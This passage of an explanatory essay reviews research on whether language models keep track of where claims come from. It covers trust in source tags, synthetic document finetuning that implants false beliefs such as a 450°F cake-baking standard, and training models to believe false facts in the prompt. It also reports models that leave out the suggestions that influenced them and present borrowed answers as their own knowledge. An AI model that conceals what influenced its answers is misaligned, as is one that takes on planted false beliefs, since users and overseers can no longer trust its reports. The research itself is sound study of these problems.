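Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly mitigates the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since the Predictor might have internal representations that it can't put into statements. They claim that, with enough computation, the Predictor will very rarely be confident about something when the ideal reasoner isn't. In his talk, Bengio said that such a system may withhold what it knows but doesn't lie when it expresses high confidence. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge on the ideal reasoner's, which wouldn't happen if the Predictor had learned to report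 what experts agree on.

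## What language models do with the sources of claims

The Scientist AI paper reports no experiments, but other researchers have tested how ordinary language models handle sources. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. When someone uses the model, it responds to a text called a prompt. A source can get lost during training or use. Training on "The hoax website says that the bridge is closed" might simply make the model say that the bridge is closed. The model might also use a claim from its prompt without saying where the claim came from. Models don't store source tags that researchers could look up, so researchers have to infer from a model's answers or its internal activity whether it still connects a claim with a source.

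### Learning which tags to trust

A model could at least absorb more from sources that have proved right. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights. They gave famous people random aliases and trained the model on definitions, which said whom an alias stood for, and on questions with answers, which gave facts about the person behind it. Each definition began with one of two tags, random six-character strings that the model could not have learned a meaning for before. Definitions with the first tag were always right, and those with the second were always wrong. For example, if a definition with the first tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra.

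In a second round of training, the model saw definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions or answers. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model did slightly but consistently better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second round rewarded it for treating the two tags differently, so the first round must have changed how it learned.

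Ana also takes more from a newspaper with a good record. The researchers' result shows that a tag can affect how much of a claim the model absorbs. But they asked the model about xyz and never about who had said what, so the result doesn't show that the model still links the tag to the claim afterwards.

The model may not have learned trust in quite the ordinary sense, either. In a test that asked directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, which had always marked correct definitions. Distrust of the unreliable tag would explain why the model did worst on that tag's definitions, but not why it did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this. When they combined the two rounds of training into one, the model did better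 with the reliable tag than with the new one.

### Documents labelled as false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used plain-English labels in *Believe It or Not*, a study of synthetic document finetuning. In this method, one model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted, and researchers train a second model on them. In one case, the documents treated 450°F as the standard temperature for baking a cake, when the standard is about 350°F. The researchers normally used 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

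A model that repeats a claim may be doing no more than repeating it, so they measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- **Generality.** They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked whether it relied on 450°F.
- **Robustness.** They told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.
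- **Internal representation.** They trained a "probe", a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, and looked at which side the implanted claim fell on.

The first test comes closest to measuring whether the model has detached the claim from its source. A model that had learned only "Some documents say that cakes bake at 450°F" would not necessarily set an oven to that temperature.

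The researchers tried to implant 24 false claims in the model. These included claims about events before and after the end of its original training data, subtle technical errors, and egregious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Implanted claims scored well on most of the tests unless they were egregious. Implanting a claim usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A persuasive prompt could also make the model use a false claim, but the model often abandoned it when challenged.

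It hardly mattered how reputable the sources seemed. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the model came to believe the claim equally well each time. This is consistent with the experiment with the random tags, because there the model had thousands of chances to learn which tag went with correct definitions, and here it had no record to judge the names by.

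Labelling the documents as false did little more:

| What the researchers added | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| A line at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Weaker belief in egregious falsehoods, little or no change for other claims |
| The same line, with a summary of the story that pointed out its false parts | The same |
| An instruction, at the top of each document, to pretend that the false story was true | No belief in egregious falsehoods, and weaker belief in other claims on one of the tests |
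| The same kind of instruction, but with conversations in place of documents | No belief in any of the claims once the researchers removed the instruction |

When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it noticed the disclaimer and recognized that the documents were false. Yet training on them still left it believing the more plausible claims, despite the disclaimer.

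The training method may explain this. It rewards the model for predicting the next word, and a model that treats 450°F as standard will do well on an article about baking at 450°F, whether or not the article carries a warning. A model that had learned "Articles with this warning describe cakes baked at 450°F" would do equally well. Ordinary training therefore neither forces the model to drop the warning nor penalizes the model for dropping it.

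Slocum and colleagues think the instruction to pretend worked because training changed a role the model was playing without changing its ordinary answers. McCarthy's program similarly reasoned inside the Sherlock Holmes stories without concluding anything about real people. The instruction gave the model a separate context that lasted only as long as the instruction, whereas a warning only describes the text as false.

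This is some evidence that including source tags in the training text isn't enough to make them work. Scientist AI doesn't depend only on including them, because it is also trained to assign a probability to the claim itself.

### Using a claim without citing the prompt

Researchers who implant claims with synthetic documents must train the model again for each new claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever its prompt listed under the heading "facts". They generated about ten thousand false claims and several hundred documents for each. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these documents, each time with the relevant claim in the prompt, and tested it on claims outside the training set.

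They count the model as believing a claim only if it acts on the claim and never mentions the prompt as the claim's source, either in its answer or in the reasoning it writes beforehand. By "believes" they mean that the model behaves as if it believes the claim.

The original model met this standard 9% of the time on simple questions about the new claims. When it went along with a claim, it almost always attributed the claim to the prompt. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after 10,000. However, the test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower on false claims from two public collections.

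In two tests that challenged its belief, the model also abandoned the false claim more often than models trained on documents about that one claim. In the first, the user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources contradicted it. In the second, the user's question assumed the truth, so the model had to correct the user to stand by the false claim. The model also cited the prompt much more often when it had a practical task, such as debugging code.

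Claims about events after the original training data ended were an exception on every test, and the model fell well short on them. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no earlier knowledge of these events, so it attributes the claims to the prompt. Similarly, a person who has just heard of a place for the first time can usually say who mentioned it.

The requirement that the model not cite the prompt is meant to separate claims the model holds from claims it merely reports. The test shows that the model uses a claim, but it can detect a source tag only in what the model writes, which can be misleading in two ways.

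Speakers can name their source and still believe the claim, as Quechua speakers do when they mark a statement as something they saw. By Sutradhar and Roger's standard, these speakers would not believe any statement they marked this way. Sutradhar and Roger reasonably want to exclude answers like "The provided facts state that…", which may only report the prompt, but their rule also excludes an answer that cites the prompt and then says the claim is true.

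The opposite error is more serious. The model never trained on the test claims, so it can only have got them from the prompt. Its use of a claim therefore still depends on a source, although its answer doesn't mention one. The test identifies claims whose source goes unmentioned, which may still have a source tag.

Further training made this harder to judge. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt, and it cited the prompt less often afterwards. It may have learned to treat the claims as its own knowledge, or only not to mention their source. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that training a model against a measure makes the measure harder to trust.

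They therefore examined the model's internal activity with a "Jacobian lens", which translates activity in the middle layers into the words it points towards. When the original model had a false claim in its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained model, they came up no more often for false claims than for true ones. This is evidence that the trained model doesn't internally mark the claims as false. But someone can attribute a claim to the prompt without thinking it false. Words like "provided" or "according to" would be better evidence of a hidden source tag.

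### Crediting a source only when it mattered

Models often fail to mention a source even when no one has trained them to hide it. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked eleven frontier models factual questions and had a user suggest an answer. They instructed each model to end with a line naming whatever it had relied on, or "none". To find out whether the suggestion had made a difference, they asked the same question four more times without it:

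- The suggestion was *influential* if the model gave the suggested answer with it, but at most once in the four tries without it.
- It was *not influential* if the model didn't give the suggested answer, or gave it at least three times out of four without any suggestion.
- They left out the cases in between.

Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two credited suggestions more often, including those that had no influence. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions and 65% of the others, so its credits carried little information about which suggestions were influential. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others. A model can be scored by averaging the share of influential suggestions it credits and the share of other suggestions it correctly leaves out. GPT-5.5 scored 66% on this measure,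 and none of the others scored higher. A model that answered at random would score 50%.

So when a model gives an answer without naming a source, the answer may still depend on one. This is a problem for any test that treats the lack of a named source as a sign of belief, including Sutradhar and Roger's.

Zhou and colleagues then trained models on their own earlier answers with only the last line changed. The new line named the suggestion if removing it would have changed the answer, and said "none" otherwise. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49% to 86%. For comparison, a model trained to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning scored 74% on its reasoning but 50% on its final answer. That model could acknowledge the suggestion's influence in its reasoning but omit it from the answer it gave the user.

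The improvement didn't always carry over to other kinds of source. After training on users' suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B's score for crediting the output of software tools fell from 72% to 53%. Training on four kinds of source fixed this and helped with some new kinds. But when a prompt contained two conflicting answers and the influential one came from another AI, the trained Qwen models credited it in only 8% to 9% of cases. The models seem to have learned partly which kinds of source to mention, and only partly how to judge whether a source had influenced their answer.

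A model answering a question cannot run itself again without the suggestion, so it must estimate whether it would have given the same answer. The estimate was worse when the model's own knowledge was uncertain. In this respect, the models resemble people who work out where a memory came from by how it feels. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of the trained model's omissions, and in 32 of them it presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge. They claim that training can make the models' reports more accurate, but not that any of the models can introspect.

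### Whether models recognize their own words

A chatbot has to distinguish its own statements from the user's before it can judge how far to trust its own. If it attributes its own earlier mistake to the user, it may count the mistake as new evidence.

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a memory test from psychology for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. In some trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In others, it received only the first word and had to make up a second. The model wrote the second word in both cases, but the user had supplied it only in the first. They then asked the model whether the word had come from outside or from itself.

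When the question came immediately, all six models recognized their own words every time, which Ranjan and colleagues attribute to the made-up word still being in the text. A model that always claimed the word as its own would also get a perfect score on those trials, so the score alone doesn't show that the models could tell their own words from supplied ones. Scores on the supplied words ranged from 100% for the largest Llama models in some conditions to 48% for a small Gemma model, which is no better than guessing.

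In a second experiment, the models worked through a block of pairs before answering any questions about them. Without feedback, they were now right about 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. They answered "external" too often, including for about 62% of their own words. One version of Gemma 3 called all its own words external in 376 of 400 runs.

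The researchers also ran the test with feedback, telling the model after each answer whether it was right. Accuracy was then almost equal for the two kinds of word, at about 57% each, which is also the average of the 38% and 76% scored without feedback. Over the six models together, feedback therefore removed the bias towards "external" without making the models any better at telling the two kinds of word apart. Individual models differed greatly, though. One started to swap "internal" and "external" systematically, while others became more accurate.

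Ranjan and colleagues also found that, after the delay, a model's confidence had no clear relation to whether it was right, once they allowed for differences between models and conditions.

The failure is odd because anyone with the transcript could answer every question by checking whether the word appears in the user's message. The experiment shows that a system can have a complete record of sources and still not use it. The models were fairly small, and the word-pair task is artificial. People doing it also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they were shown. The results don't show how well the strongest current models would do on the same test, or how often such mistakes occur in ordinary conversations.

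### Recall and retrieved text

A model can also confuse what it learned in training with what it has just read. Many AI systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Suppose a retrieved passage says that the capital of France is Paris, and the model answers "Paris". The answer would be the same whether the model took it from the passage or recalled it from training.

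Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, recorded a model's internal activity with and without a passage, and trained a classifier to tell from these recordings whether the passage had been in the model's training data. The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random passage from the training data above a random one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored between 0.71 and 0.95 on nine models, while methods that used only how predictable the text was for the model scored at most 0.60.

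But the "seen" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018, so the classifier may have learned to tell older pages from newer ones. The researchers ruled out some other explanations, such as differences in topic. They also pointed out that their method can't certify the source of any single answer, since a model that has seen a passage before may still be reading it now.

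*The Attribution Blind Spot*, a second paper by Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), repeated the test with better labels. It used five Pythia models whose developers had shuffled the training data and recorded its order, so the group could compare passages from before and after a known point in training. The same kind of signal now scored between 0.505 and 0.510 at detecting whether a model had seen a passage, which is indistinguishable from guessing. It scored 0.508 on another model, OLMo, but that test was too small to detect a weak signal reliably. The two papers used different models, so the second doesn't prove that dates explain the first result, but it is the better test.

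The researchers had more success when the passage conflicted with the model's memory. If the passage gives Rome as the capital, for example, the answer shows which source the model followed. In 120 such cases, a Llama model followed the passage 75 times and its memory 37 times, and gave some other answer 8 times. In a related test, it still followed the passage when the researchers paraphrased it, but only half as often when they shuffled its words. The amount by which the conflicting passage changed the model's internal activity predicted very well which source the model would follow, with a score of 0.96.

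Yu and colleagues also changed OLMo's answer in 215 of 1,000 conflicts between the passage and its memory by pushing its internal activity in a fixed direction. When the passage and memory agreed, OLMo still gave the right answer 97% of the time.

None of this identifies the source when the passage and the model's memory agree. There may be no single source, because the model might have answered "Paris" from either one alone, just as Ana's program had two separate ways to derive that the bridge was closed.
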